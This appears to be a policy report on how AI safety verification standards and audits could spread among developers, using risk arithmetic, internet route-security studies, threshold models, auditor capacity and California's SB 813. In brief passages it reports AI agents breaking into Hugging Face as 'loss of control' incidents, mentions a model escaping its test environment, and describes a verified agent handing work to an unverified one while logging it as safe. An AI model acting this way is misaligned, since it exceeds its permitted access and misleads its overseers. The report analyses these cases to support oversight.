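| Adopters out of ten | Yearly risk, no leakage | Yearly risk, leakage doubles the risk at non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% (nothing to leak) |
| 2 | 35.0% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 48.9% |
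| 6 | 23.3% | 38.2% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Eight adopters achieve about 77% of the reduction in risk that all ten would. This is far better than the strict weakest-link rule predicts, but the two holdouts together carry more risk (9.75%) than the eight adopters together (7.7%). With leakage, eight adopters achieve only about 49% of the full reduction. If the risk at each holdout rose to 19%, nearly four times its original level, the world would be no safer than with no adopters.

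The last column also suggests that a standard with only two or four adopters could do net harm. That is probably too pessimistic, since two adopters have less activity to lose to others than eight do, and it would take a lot of displaced activity to double the risk at eight other developers. Still, the possibility of net harm means that an estimate of protection needs a figure for leakage from the first stage on. Kunreuther and Heal give an example with burglar alarms. A thief picks one of n identical houses at random, so each has a 1/n chance of being burgled. If one owner installs an alarm with a visible sign, the thief chooses among the other houses, and the chance for each rises to 1/(n − 1). The alarm protects its owner, but the neighbourhood has as many burglaries as before.

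Someone who wants to misuse AI can choose a model in the same way. They need only one capable model that answers, so eight verified models that refuse would delay them only a little. The strict weakest-link rule is therefore close to right for misuse. The 5% and 1% figures suit accidents better, because nobody chooses which developer has one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore hold that coordination against catastrophic AI risk must be global and cover nearly everyone to be effective. The one exception they allow is that American rules alone might be enough for a while if the United States kept its lead through strict export controls on AI chips and very strong security for model weights. The calculation counts a developer among the ten only if it could cause the disaster, and the export controls would keep foreign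 developers out of that count.

### When failures are not independent

The formula for ten developers multiplies their chances, which is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that learning of a disaster at one developer would not change your estimate of the chances at the others. Independence is doubtful because developers use similar methods and training data, and adopters of one standard may even use the same auditors and tests.

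At the opposite extreme, failures coincide completely, so any circumstances bad enough to cause a disaster at a 1% developer also cause one at every 5% developer. The total risk then equals that of the riskiest developer, which is 5% with either zero or eight adopters and 1% with ten. Complete correlation therefore lowers the total risk, but it also means that adoption doesn't reduce that risk until every developer adopts, as in the strict weakest-link rule. Since nobody knows how strongly real failures would be correlated, an estimate should give both ends of the range, which are 16.7% and 5% for eight adopters.

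A flaw in the standard itself can also correlate developers' risks. Suppose all ten developers adopt, but there is a 20% chance each year that the shared test misses the danger that matters. In such a year every developer's risk returns to 5%, and in other years it is zero. Each developer's average risk is still 1%, and the chance of at least one disaster falls slightly, from 9.6% to 8.0%. But the chance of two or more in the same year rises from 0.4% to 1.7%. Kunreuther and Heal assume in their airline model that several failures are no worse than one. If a second disaster would strike while governments were still struggling with the first, that assumption is wrong, and it would be safer for adopters to use different auditors and tests.

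### Half of the internet adopts, in a simulation

These formulas leave out what adopters do when a verified option and a cheaper unverified one are both available, which turned out to matter a great deal on the internet.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP by itself cannot check these announcements, so a network can make a false one to attract other people's traffic and then read or block it. Engineers have developed two kinds of check. Origin validation checks whether a network is entitled to announce a block of addresses. Path validation also checks the route traffic would take to reach those addresses, and is more work to install.

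*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) simulated how much protection path validation would add if only some networks had it and origin validation already worked everywhere. The simulations used a September 2012 map of 39,056 networks. In each run, one network attacked another by falsely claiming a direct link to it, and the simulation measured the share of remaining networks that still chose a genuine route to the target. With origin validation alone, that share already averaged at least 60%, because the attacker could not claim to be the target itself, which made the false route one step longer.

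An adopter of path validation has to rank validated routes against unvalidated ones, because ignoring unvalidated routes would cut it off from every network that has not adopted. An earlier survey asked 100 network operators how they would do this. Only 10% would always take the validated route, while 20% would consider cost first and 41% would consider both cost and route length first. The rest did not answer.

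| How adopters choose a route | Operators who would do so | Highest possible share of networks on a genuine route, whoever adopts | Gain for 17 large content providers in the simulated rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 10% | About 100% | At least 26 points |
| Cost, then security | 20% | 89% | At least 9.4 points |
| Cost, then length, then security | 41% | 75% | At least 4 points |

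With the most popular ranking, path validation could add at most 15 points to the original 60%, even if every network adopted it. The researchers also simulated adoption by the 113 most important carriers and the small networks that depend on them, about half of all networks. The average gain across all targets was about 24 points if adopters put security first, and far less under the other two rankings.

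The main reason is the downgrade attack. In one example from the map, a web-hosting company pays a large carrier for its connection and normally has a validated route straight to that carrier. An attacker offers the company a false route to the carrier through a network that carries the company's traffic for free. The company looks at cost first, so it drops the validated route and sends its traffic to the attacker. Path validation protects neither the company nor the carrier in this case, even though both have installed it.

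Which networks adopted mattered more than how many did. When the 13 largest carriers and their dependent networks, together a fifth of the internet, adopted, adopters gained less than 0.2 points on average unless they put security first. With 13 carriers from the next tier and somewhat fewer dependent networks, the gain was about 1 point. Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, among others, had recommended starting with the largest carriers.

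More adoption sometimes made networks that had not adopted path validation less safe. One such network, a Polish internet provider, had been reaching a music service by a short, genuine route through a larger network. When the larger network adopted path validation, it switched to a longer, validated route. The attacker's false route was now shorter, so the Polish provider chose it. More often, though, non-adopters became safer because a neighbour adopted and stopped passing on false routes. Only ranking security last when choosing routes guarantees that no network ends up worse off, but that ranking also protects least.

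Lychev and colleagues warn that the number of validated routes on a normal day is therefore a poor measure of security. They start with that number and subtract the routes that adopters abandon under attack and the routes of networks that would have been safe anyway. Then they add the gains to networks that haven't adopted and subtract the harm to them.

The same calculation would improve estimates for AI. A bank that has a verified model but sends routine jobs to a cheaper unverified one behaves like the web-hosting company, yet a count of adopters would still include it in full. A hospital whose model was already safe becomes no safer when that model is certified. The percentages do not carry over to AI, because they come from a simplified routing model in which all adopters rank routes in the same way. The overall trends did hold when the researchers added about 550,000 possible links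 that their map might have missed.

### What partial route checking protects in practice

Origin validation has since spread widely enough for people to measure its effects. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce the block, but the record protects nobody unless other networks filter out announcements that contradict it.

Signing is well ahead of filtering. In mid-2026, 67% of routes had a signed record, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past*. The article also cites measurements showing that only 12.3% of networks are fully protected by filtering and 36.2% do no filtering at all. These filtering figures are several steps removed from their original source, and *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) gives estimates of the number of networks that filter ranging from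 several hundred to over three thousand.

Protection is better than these low figures suggest. Kentik, a network analysis company, found that announcements that contradict a signed record rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many major networks reject them. The Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* describes an earlier analysis that put the limit at half. A large carrier that rejects these announcements also protects the networks that get their routes from it, so a count of networks understates the effect of the carrier's adoption.

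Attackers can do better by announcing a smaller block of someone else's addresses, since routers prefer the more specific route. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* cites earlier work, according to which such attacks would still succeed 40% of the time with 60% of networks filtering. Protection then equals coverage, as it does when a system harms only its own users.

Filtering achieved much more than path validation in the simulation, probably because a network that filters discards a bad announcement, while most adopters of path validation would only have ranked it lower. But filtering lags behind signing because discarding announcements is risky. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains in *Routing security in APAC* (2026) that operators sign first because it is easy and safe, and put off filtering because they fear dropping traffic or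 rejecting legitimate routes by mistake. AI firms may well do the same, collecting certificates long before they start to turn away unverified partners.

Partial filtering also creates the risk of a "stealthy" hijack. A network that filters discards the false announcement, but it may still send its traffic to a neighbour that accepted the announcement and forwards the traffic to the attacker. The filtering network's own records show no sign of the hijack, so an operator who checks only those records would conclude that the network is safe. The equivalent in AI would be a verified agent that passes a task to an unverified subcontractor and logs the job as completed safely.

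### How long the protection lasts

All of these estimates apply to a single point in time, but a model that only one developer can build today may have free equivalents next year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Other estimates of this gap range from three to twelve months, depending on the ability.

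Suppose a standard binds only closed developers and succeeds in stopping their models from helping with cyberattacks. If a closed model first acquires a dangerous new hacking skill in January and open models lag by four months, an unverified open model will have the same skill in May. The standard can keep the skill from almost everyone until then, but afterward only from people who cannot or will not switch to the open model. Strong protection therefore lasts for four of the first 36 months after the skill appears, or 11% of the time. It does not return after that, because nobody can recall a published model.

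Four months can still give a lot of protection if software companies use the closed model to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers will look for in May. The value of the standard then depends on how much they can repair in that time, which the number of developers who have signed doesn't measure.

Verification can also shorten closed models' head start over open ones. If closed developers must wait two months for an audit before each release and open developers don't, the public gets the verified model only two months before the open one. The head start shrinks less if open developers depend on studying released closed models, since the audit then delays them too.

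A standard for closed developers remains useful after open models catch up four months later. Harm to a system's own users still falls in proportion to coverage, and many people will stay with a closed chatbot even when an open one is just as capable. The lag also matters little for accidents inside a company before release, such as a new model escaping its test environment. The most advanced models are the most likely to cause new kinds of accidents, and for now closed developers build them first. A standard that covers all the leading closed developers would therefore apply where such an accident is likely to happen first, even if no open developer joined.

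The four-month lag measures general ability, not danger. An open model can match a closed one on most tests but trail far behind it in biology, or lead it in a narrow skill its developer happened to train. Anyone who relies on the lag to protect against a particular harm should measure it for that harm, and again after each major open release.

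## Choose who adopts first

Most standards begin with a few adopters, and whoever designs the rollout usually has some say in which ones. The choice affects how much harm the standard prevents in its first years and whether other firms follow, though the second effect is much harder to predict.

### One missing firm can stop the rest

The threshold model is the usual tool for thinking about this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must do something before that person does it too, because the benefits of joining then begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no decision that depends on what others decide, such as whether to strike or adopt an invention.

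Suppose ten AI developers are deciding whether to adopt a standard. The first will join even if no others have, the second will join once one other has, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for all nine others. Their thresholds are therefore 0 through 9. The first firm joins, which brings in the second, which brings in the third, until all ten have joined.

If the third firm's threshold rises from 2 to 3, the first two firms still join, but every remaining firm is waiting for at least three adopters, so adoption stops at two. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. A journalist would probably write that the industry had rejected the standard, although nine of the ten firms are as willing to adopt it as before. Granovetter warned against inferring members' attitudes from a group's behaviour in this way.

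Adoption starts spreading again if a government pays or requires any one of the eight holdouts to join. That makes three adopters, and the other seven firms then follow one after another. The payment can end once all ten have joined, because each firm then has nine other adopters. If the payment ends before the others have reacted, the subsidised firm may leave, and adoption would fall back to two firms.

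When the gap is wider, more firms must be paid to adopt. If the third, fourth and fifth firms will each adopt only after four others have, paying one of them brings in only that firm, while paying two brings in all three. A subsidy programme with half the necessary budget may therefore achieve almost nothing.

For larger groups, Granovetter gives the rule

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Adoption stops when F(r) = r. The result can be extremely sensitive to small differences. Take 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, a case that Granovetter also considers. With a standard deviation of 12.2, about six people join. With 12.3, nearly everybody does.

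It would therefore be more useful to ask each firm which others would have to join first than to ask whether it supports the standard. Firms may not answer honestly. A developer may also be waiting for its closest rival or its biggest customer rather than for any three firms. The simple model leaves out such differences because it counts every adopter equally.

### Ten early adopters on a simulated internet

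A 2011 simulation shows how much the choice of early adopters can matter. In *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg looked for a way to spread path validation, which checks the whole route that internet traffic takes. They assumed that internet providers would spend money on security only if it helped their revenue.

Their map showed about 36,000 networks as of December 2010. About 6,000 were providers, which carry traffic for paying customers. Most of the rest were "stubs", such as banks and universities, which have no customers of their own on the network. Stubs make up 85% of all networks.

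The plan required little of adopters. They had to prefer a validated route only when it was otherwise as good as the alternative. Providers installed a light version of path validation for stubs, and this version signs a stub's own announcements but doesn't check anyone else's.

In the main simulation, ten companies started with path validation. Five were large sources of content: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight. The other five were the best-connected of the largest carriers: Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent. Every other provider then adopted if it expected this to increase its customer traffic by more than 5%. This threshold represented the cost of adoption.

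Providers had a reason to follow the early adopters because they competed for traffic. In one example from the map, two providers offered Sprint equally good routes to the same stub, and Sprint happened to use the first provider. The second adopted path validation in the first round and won Sprint's traffic to the stub. By the fourth round, the first provider had lost 3% of its original traffic to competitors and adopted path validation too. The map contained more than 6,500 such contests between two providers for an early adopter's traffic to a stub.

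In the first round, 548 providers and their stubs adopted, more than 5,000 networks in all. By the end, 85% of all networks had adopted, including 80% of providers. 65% of routes were validated, meaning that every network along them had adopted. That is slightly below the square of 85%, which is about 72%.

Most providers gained little in the end, and only 8% finished more than 5% ahead. The first provider in the Sprint example had at one point more than 125% of its original traffic, but it lost that gain as its competitors adopted. Providers that held out did worse, losing an average of 13%. Those losses should help persuade firms to adopt, but the reward for joining shrinks over time, so the fear of losing customers has to replace it as the motive.

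The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly low cost. When the cost was below 5%, almost any group of early adopters led to the same 85% adoption. From about 10% upwards, the choice of early adopters mattered, and the five best-connected carriers led to much more adoption than 200 networks picked at random. At 50%, even the 200 best-connected providers brought in only 53% of networks, and 96% of the adopters were stubs with the light version.

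Competition is also necessary. A fifth of the providers never adopted, because they never had to compete for customer traffic. Some adopters also had a reason to switch path validation off again. An Indian telecom company, for example, was paid for traffic that arrived through its customers, and it earned slightly more with validation off because some traffic then took that route. Gill and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of providers could be in this position for at least one destination, and they prove that networks could keep switching validation on and off forever.

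Randy Bush, a network engineer, objected to the model's assumption that every provider prefers routes through its customers. In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, Bush (2011) pointed out that several of the largest carriers had preferred other routes for decades. Gill and colleagues replied in the same email discussion that regulation and concern about security would add to the commercial pressure. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. In their paper, they say more cautiously that the model cannot predict how adoption would proceed in practice.

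The simulation also measured adoption rather than protection. Using security only to break ties between routes makes path validation easy to spread, but this way of ranking routes protected least in Lychev and colleagues' later attack simulations.

In AI, a company that buys access to models could play Sprint's role. If two models suit it equally well and it always chooses the verified one, the other model's developer has a reason to get verified. This works only if customers can easily switch between models and verification costs less than the business at stake. A developer whose model has no close substitute would feel no pressure, like the one-fifth of providers that never adopted.

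### The willing, the riskiest, the largest or the most connected

The designer of an AI standard could start with the firms that volunteer, those most likely to cause harm, those with the most users, or those that many others depend on.

Firms that volunteer are the quickest to recruit. They open their files without a court order and are more likely to forgive mistakes in the first version of a standard. In the threshold model, adoption also can't start unless at least one firm joins when nobody else has. But volunteers may be the firms with the least to fix, so the first audits may find few problems and prevent little harm. Volunteers may also press for a standard that describes what they already do. If they all pass without changing anything, the standard is probably too easy or was applied to the wrong firms first.

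Companies that volunteer do not always have a clean record. OpenAI accepted outside assessors a few months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. ITPro reports that California has since sued the company and that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Companies also volunteer because they are under pressure, and auditors may well find many problems at such companies.

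Each audit prevents the most harm if the riskiest firms go first. Suppose an audit reduces any developer's yearly risk of a disaster to 1%. Auditing a developer that starts at 10% then removes nine percentage points, as much as auditing nine developers that start at 2%.

Nobody knows which firms are riskiest until someone examines them. A ranking based on reported incidents would punish companies that report honestly. A regulator could instead use traits that are hard to hide, such as how well a model does on hacking tests, or whether it can act on other people's computers without approval. Risky firms tend to have high thresholds, so starting with them usually requires a law, and the first audits will be slow and contentious.

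The largest developers are easy to identify, and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue. A few such audits cover most users. But a standard written around the procedures of a very large company may be too expensive for small ones, which raises the thresholds of the firms that should follow. Large companies can also push evaluators into accepting poor terms.

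Size doesn't guarantee influence either. In the simulation by Gill and colleagues, the five content companies sent 10% of all traffic, but when they were the only early adopters, adoption spread about as far as it did with no early adopters. The large carriers had more influence because they carried other networks' traffic and upgraded their stubs. A popular chatbot may resemble the content companies, in that its adoption protects its own users but gives other developers little reason to follow unless customers start asking for the same certificate.

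That is the argument for starting with firms on whom others depend. They can change what adoption is worth to everyone who deals with them, and different kinds of firm can do so in different ways:

- A cloud provider rents out computing power and can write verification into its contracts. It keeps some hold on its customers because it can end the service, but a strict provider may lose them to a lenient one.
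- A chip supplier reaches nearly every developer. After the sale, however, it usually knows little about what the chips are doing.
- An agent platform, where AI agents from different companies deal with one another, can list verified agents first when several would do the job equally well.
- A large buyer, such as a health service, can ask for a certificate in its tenders. This affects only developers that want its business.

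These firms could also do part of the work for small customers, as the providers did for stubs. A cloud provider might keep secure logs for a hundred start-ups that couldn't afford to build their own. Anyone counting adopters should list these start-ups separately, because the logs don't show that anyone has tested their models.

The main drawback is that the most connected firms have conflicts of interest. Google and Microsoft sell cloud services and also develop models, so they could use a rule about which models their customers may use to exclude rivals. An outside body should therefore decide who counts as verified, and the platform should only apply the result. Such a rule would put little pressure on developers whose models people download and run on their own machines.

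A mix of voluntary and required adopters is probably best. Two or three volunteers can test the standard while large buyers and platforms announce that, from a fixed date, they will choose a verified product over an equally good unverified one. During the same period, legislators can require the riskiest developers to join. Starting with volunteers means audits don't have to wait for the riskiest firms, and the legal requirement keeps those firms from joining last.

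### There are too few auditors for everyone at once

Hundreds of providers could adopt path validation in a single round of the simulation because each could install it without an outside examiner. AI audits, however, need experienced people, who are scarce. METR, the best-known evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

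Funding is growing faster than staff. CNBC reports that METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI raised $40 million in August. But recruits need time to learn the work, and demand will jump at the end of December, when all six companies in the White House accord are supposed to have hired an auditor.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a shortage of time and people can weaken an audit. According to Mother Jones, the three investigators had only six days on site and so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They said the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

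Tests before release are rushed too. SecureBio, which tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already cut back its plans to fit the shorter period.

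By a rough calculation, an evaluator with 25 people free for this work could fully audit only about three developers a year. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI took six people four months, or two person-years, and covered one set of questions. If a full audit took four such teams, it would need eight person-years.

Suppose that is the whole supply, and that nine developers need an audit. Three of them cause 30 serious incidents a year each, three cause 10 each, and three careful ones cause 5 each, for a total of 135 a year. An audit prevents 80% of a developer's incidents from the following year on. These figures are invented. The table shows how many incidents remain in the three years after the first round of audits.

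| Order of audits | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest, middle, careful | 63 | 39 | 27 | 129 |
| Careful, riskiest, middle | 123 | 51 | 27 | 201 |
| Nobody in year 1, then riskiest, middle | 135 | 63 | 39 | 237 |
| Careful, middle, riskiest | 123 | 99 | 27 | 249 |

Every auditing order that starts in year 1 reaches full coverage by year 4, but auditing the riskiest developers last leads to almost twice as many incidents as auditing them first. If it takes a year to pass a law that makes the riskiest developers cooperate, auditing the careful volunteers in the meantime leads to fewer incidents (201) than waiting (237).

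The schedule leaves out renewals, which can take up all of the auditors' time. If a certificate lasts one year and a renewal takes as much work as the first audit, the auditors can never cover more than three developers. If a renewal takes a third of the work, they can cover three developers in the first year, then five, six and seven. In the fifth year, the seven renewals take as much time as two and a third first audits, which leaves too little time to audit an eighth developer. A cloud provider that immediately demanded certificates from all nine developers would therefore have to turn customers away or accept much lighter checks.

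### Who pays the auditor and who may talk to them

Scarcity has so far done little to help evaluators negotiate, though it should. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. Only the companies can give evaluators the access they need. If evaluators collectively refused work that fell short of a common minimum such as AEF-1, a company with a deadline for hiring an auditor would have to improve its offer, unless a less demanding firm took the job.

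Funding creates another dependence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though Anthropic said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that pooled or government money would be better in the long run. NPR reports that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it discloses that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

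OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for some of these problems, covering conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and dispute settlement. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but a standard should set a maximum.

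Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote in a post that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

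OpenAI, however, said that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. According to the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company added that it was still committed to outside assessors.

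Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers' posts give only their side. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but METR was among the four assessors that OpenAI announced in November. However, Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

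The dismissals may affect audits even if they were justified. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their private phones. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on the approved list. An employee who knows about a hidden problem may keep quiet. A standard could reduce this risk by giving auditors the right to speak privately with any employee, and by requiring the company to explain to the auditor in writing why it dismissed anyone who had been an audit contact.

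These conditions should also influence the order of audits. When there are only three places a year, an audit that gives little access takes a place from a developer that would have given more. The riskiest developers are an exception, since a company could otherwise avoid an audit by restricting access. Auditors should audit them anyway and list publicly what they were not allowed to see.

### How to recognise that adoption has stalled

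A rollout can go a year without a new adopter for harmless reasons, especially if auditors are fully booked. The easiest way to tell whether adoption has stalled is to look at the auditors' waiting list. Firms with a signed contract and a start date are only delayed. If auditors have free places and no firms are asking for them, adoption has stalled.

A broken promise to join is another sign. Suppose a developer said it would join once two of its rivals had, but four have now joined and it still hasn't. Either its threshold is higher than it claimed or it never intended to join. Whoever runs the rollout should get such conditions in writing, because otherwise a firm can keep inventing new ones.

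Adopters may also withdraw without announcing it. A company can renew the certificate for last year's model and release its new models without one. The number of adopters then stays the same while the standard covers less of what people use. Tracking the share of new releases that are verified helps detect this.

The total number of adopters can also rise while voluntary adoption has stalled. If a cloud provider enrols 300 small customers in a light check, the total jumps even if none of them chose to join. In the simulation with high costs, almost all adopters were enrolled this way. Firms that decided for themselves should therefore be counted separately. If their number has stayed flat while auditors had room for more, the next firm needs a better reason to join.

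## Make joining worthwhile for the next firm

A firm that can stay outside a verification standard will join only if it expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Joining may bring lower insurance premiums, a stronger position in court, a better reputation, or customers who prefer verified products. But the firm also has to pay an auditor, let outsiders see some of its secrets, and hold finished products back until they are approved.

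### One firm's calculation

Suppose joining costs 45, in any unit of money, and brings a fixed gain of 20. Each firm that has already joined adds another 5, for instance because more buyers recognise the certificate. These figures are invented. With n earlier adopters, the next firm at least breaks even if

20 + 5n ≥ 45

so n has to be 5 or more. If ten firms all face these figures, none will join, because the first would lose 25. Yet each would be 20 ahead if all ten joined. This is one way in which the thresholds from the previous section can arise.

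Suppose a government now buys only from verified firms, and this is worth 25 to each of them. The first firm to join breaks even (20 + 25 = 45), and each later one does better than the one before. If firms join when they would break even, all ten will join. The government could drop the rule once six had joined, because each would then have five other members, which is enough for it to break even without the rule.

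A weaker rule may achieve nothing on its own. If it is worth only 15, a firm needs two earlier adopters instead of five, but still nobody goes first. Two volunteers would be enough to start the process, so combining a modest rule with a few volunteers can succeed when either alone would fail.

The result also depends on whether the 25 is a gain for each firm or a fixed amount of business that they share. If verified firms split contracts worth 25 in total, the first one breaks even as before. The second would get 20 + 5 + 12.5 = 37.5, so it would stay out. Contracts worth 50 in total would be enough for all ten to join, but the third firm would get 46.7, which is only just enough.

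Reducing the cost by 25 has the same effect as adding 25 to the gains, and for a large developer most of the cost probably comes from delay rather than the auditor's fee. If a developer expects $100 million a month from a new model, a two-week wait for an audit postpones about $50 million in sales. If a tenth of those customers permanently switch to a rival, the delay costs $5 million, while an AAL-2 audit starts at around $1 million. Letting auditors start work during training, so that they finish by the planned release date, might therefore persuade more developers to join than paying their audit fees would.

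Researchers face the same problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct for safety researchers and treats its adoption as a coordination problem in which whoever goes first is at a disadvantage. The paper includes a small pilot review of ten AI alignment papers, none of which cited an independent check of its central claim.

### Purchasing rules and demand from deployers

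A purchasing rule is the simplest way to raise the gains from joining, since a large buyer can introduce one without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an audit before they buy AI for high-stakes sectors such as health and defence. The rule should specify the level of assurance, the risks the audit must cover, and the accreditation the auditor needs. A rule that omits any of these is easy to evade. For example, a hospital worried about wrong doses gets little from an audit of data security.

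Governments have been slow to use their purchasing this way. California considered a mild version in SB 813, one of the two auditing laws its governor signed in September. Under the January 2026 draft, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a state commission would have used independent verifiers' standards to advise the departments that buy AI. Legislators removed the commission in August, and the signed law has no purchasing rule.

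Even a strict rule affects only firms that want to sell to the government. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, for example, a developer that does not prioritise releasing products. A developer could also have only its government version verified and sell a different one to everyone else, so the contract should require the audit to cover the developer's other versions too.

Private deployers can make the same demand, and there are far more of them. How much they will pay for verification depends on who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital expects $400,000 a year in claims over a chatbot's dosing errors, and a verified chatbot would cut that by 80%. The hospital should be willing to pay up to $320,000 a year more for the verified one. If the contract makes the developer liable, or if an insurer pays the claims without raising the premium, the hospital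 saves nothing and will buy the cheaper product.

Hospitals, however, are unlikely to pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. Their demand might improve a model's dosing advice without making the model harder to misuse or steal. Brundage and colleagues add that some developers may gain in the short run by cutting corners, and that it is unclear how much market pressure can restrain developers in a young industry where profits may be years away. They conclude that buyers, insurers and investors may not create enough demand, even with strong government purchasing rules.

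### Insurance

An insurer can charge verified firms less, or refuse to cover unverified ones. It has a reason to choose good auditors, because it pays for the losses caused by problems they miss.

Insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues report that some have begun moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others offer special AI cover. The AI Underwriting Company, which issues the AIUC-1 certificate, also sells insurance, and two of Brundage's co-authors work there.

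Many firms still have general insurance policies written without AI in mind. A firm that believes its old policy would pay for AI losses has little reason to buy separate AI cover, or to have an audit that would make that cover cheaper. Insurers often need a government's approval to exclude a risk, and those with a strong market position may prefer to put off the decision. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to rule quickly on requests for exclusions, whichever way they decide. They also want public buyers to require frontier developers to have explicit AI cover. The US government eventually helped to clarify policies in a similar way for cyberattacks.

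Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses, such as refunds that an AI customer-service agent promises by mistake. After a few thousand such cases, an insurer knows what they cost and whether audited agents cause fewer of them. There are no such records for a stolen model that helps someone make a weapon, and the damage could exceed everything the insurer and the developer own. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, whether it causes $20 billion or $2 trillion in damage, so neither it nor its insurer has any extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to help mainly with the use of AI systems, and less with the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

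### What California's SB 813 gives a verified firm

Governments can also reward verification by making verified firms harder to sue. SB 813 was originally meant to do this, but legislators removed nearly all of the protection before the governor signed it.

| Version | Effect of verification if someone sues over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate in force at the time of the injury is a defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
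| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the injured person can try to prove otherwise |
| January and June 2026 | No protection listed |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Under the March 2025 draft of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and certification would have brought legal immunity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticised this immunity for removing a reason to be careful and leaving injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The committee also noted that Fathom, the nonprofit sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer attorneys both opposed the bill.

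Such a defence would have been a strong incentive to join. If the firm in the example above expected to pay 30 a year in damages, and the defence defeated most of the claims, the defence could be worth the 25 needed to make the first firm join. But the firm would gain largely by not compensating people it had injured. Once certified, it would also have less reason to fix dangers that the certifier had missed.

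The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the weaker presumption in the May 2025 version of the bill. By January 2026 that presumption was gone too, and TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The June draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), had two levels of state standards, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for safety. Amendments on 24 August removed both levels.

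The signed law, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a legal status for independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as experts in assessing risk. An IVO may charge the company it examines a normal fee, but the fee must not depend on the result. The state must publish a statement that it is not endorsing any AI system.

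One sentence in the law helps audited firms in court. In a lawsuit over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is relevant but does not settle the case. The provision covers deployers as well as developers. It does not require that an IVO carried out the audit, and it does not mention the audit's result or which side should benefit. An injured person could presumably cite an audit that had warned the company about the fault that caused the injury.

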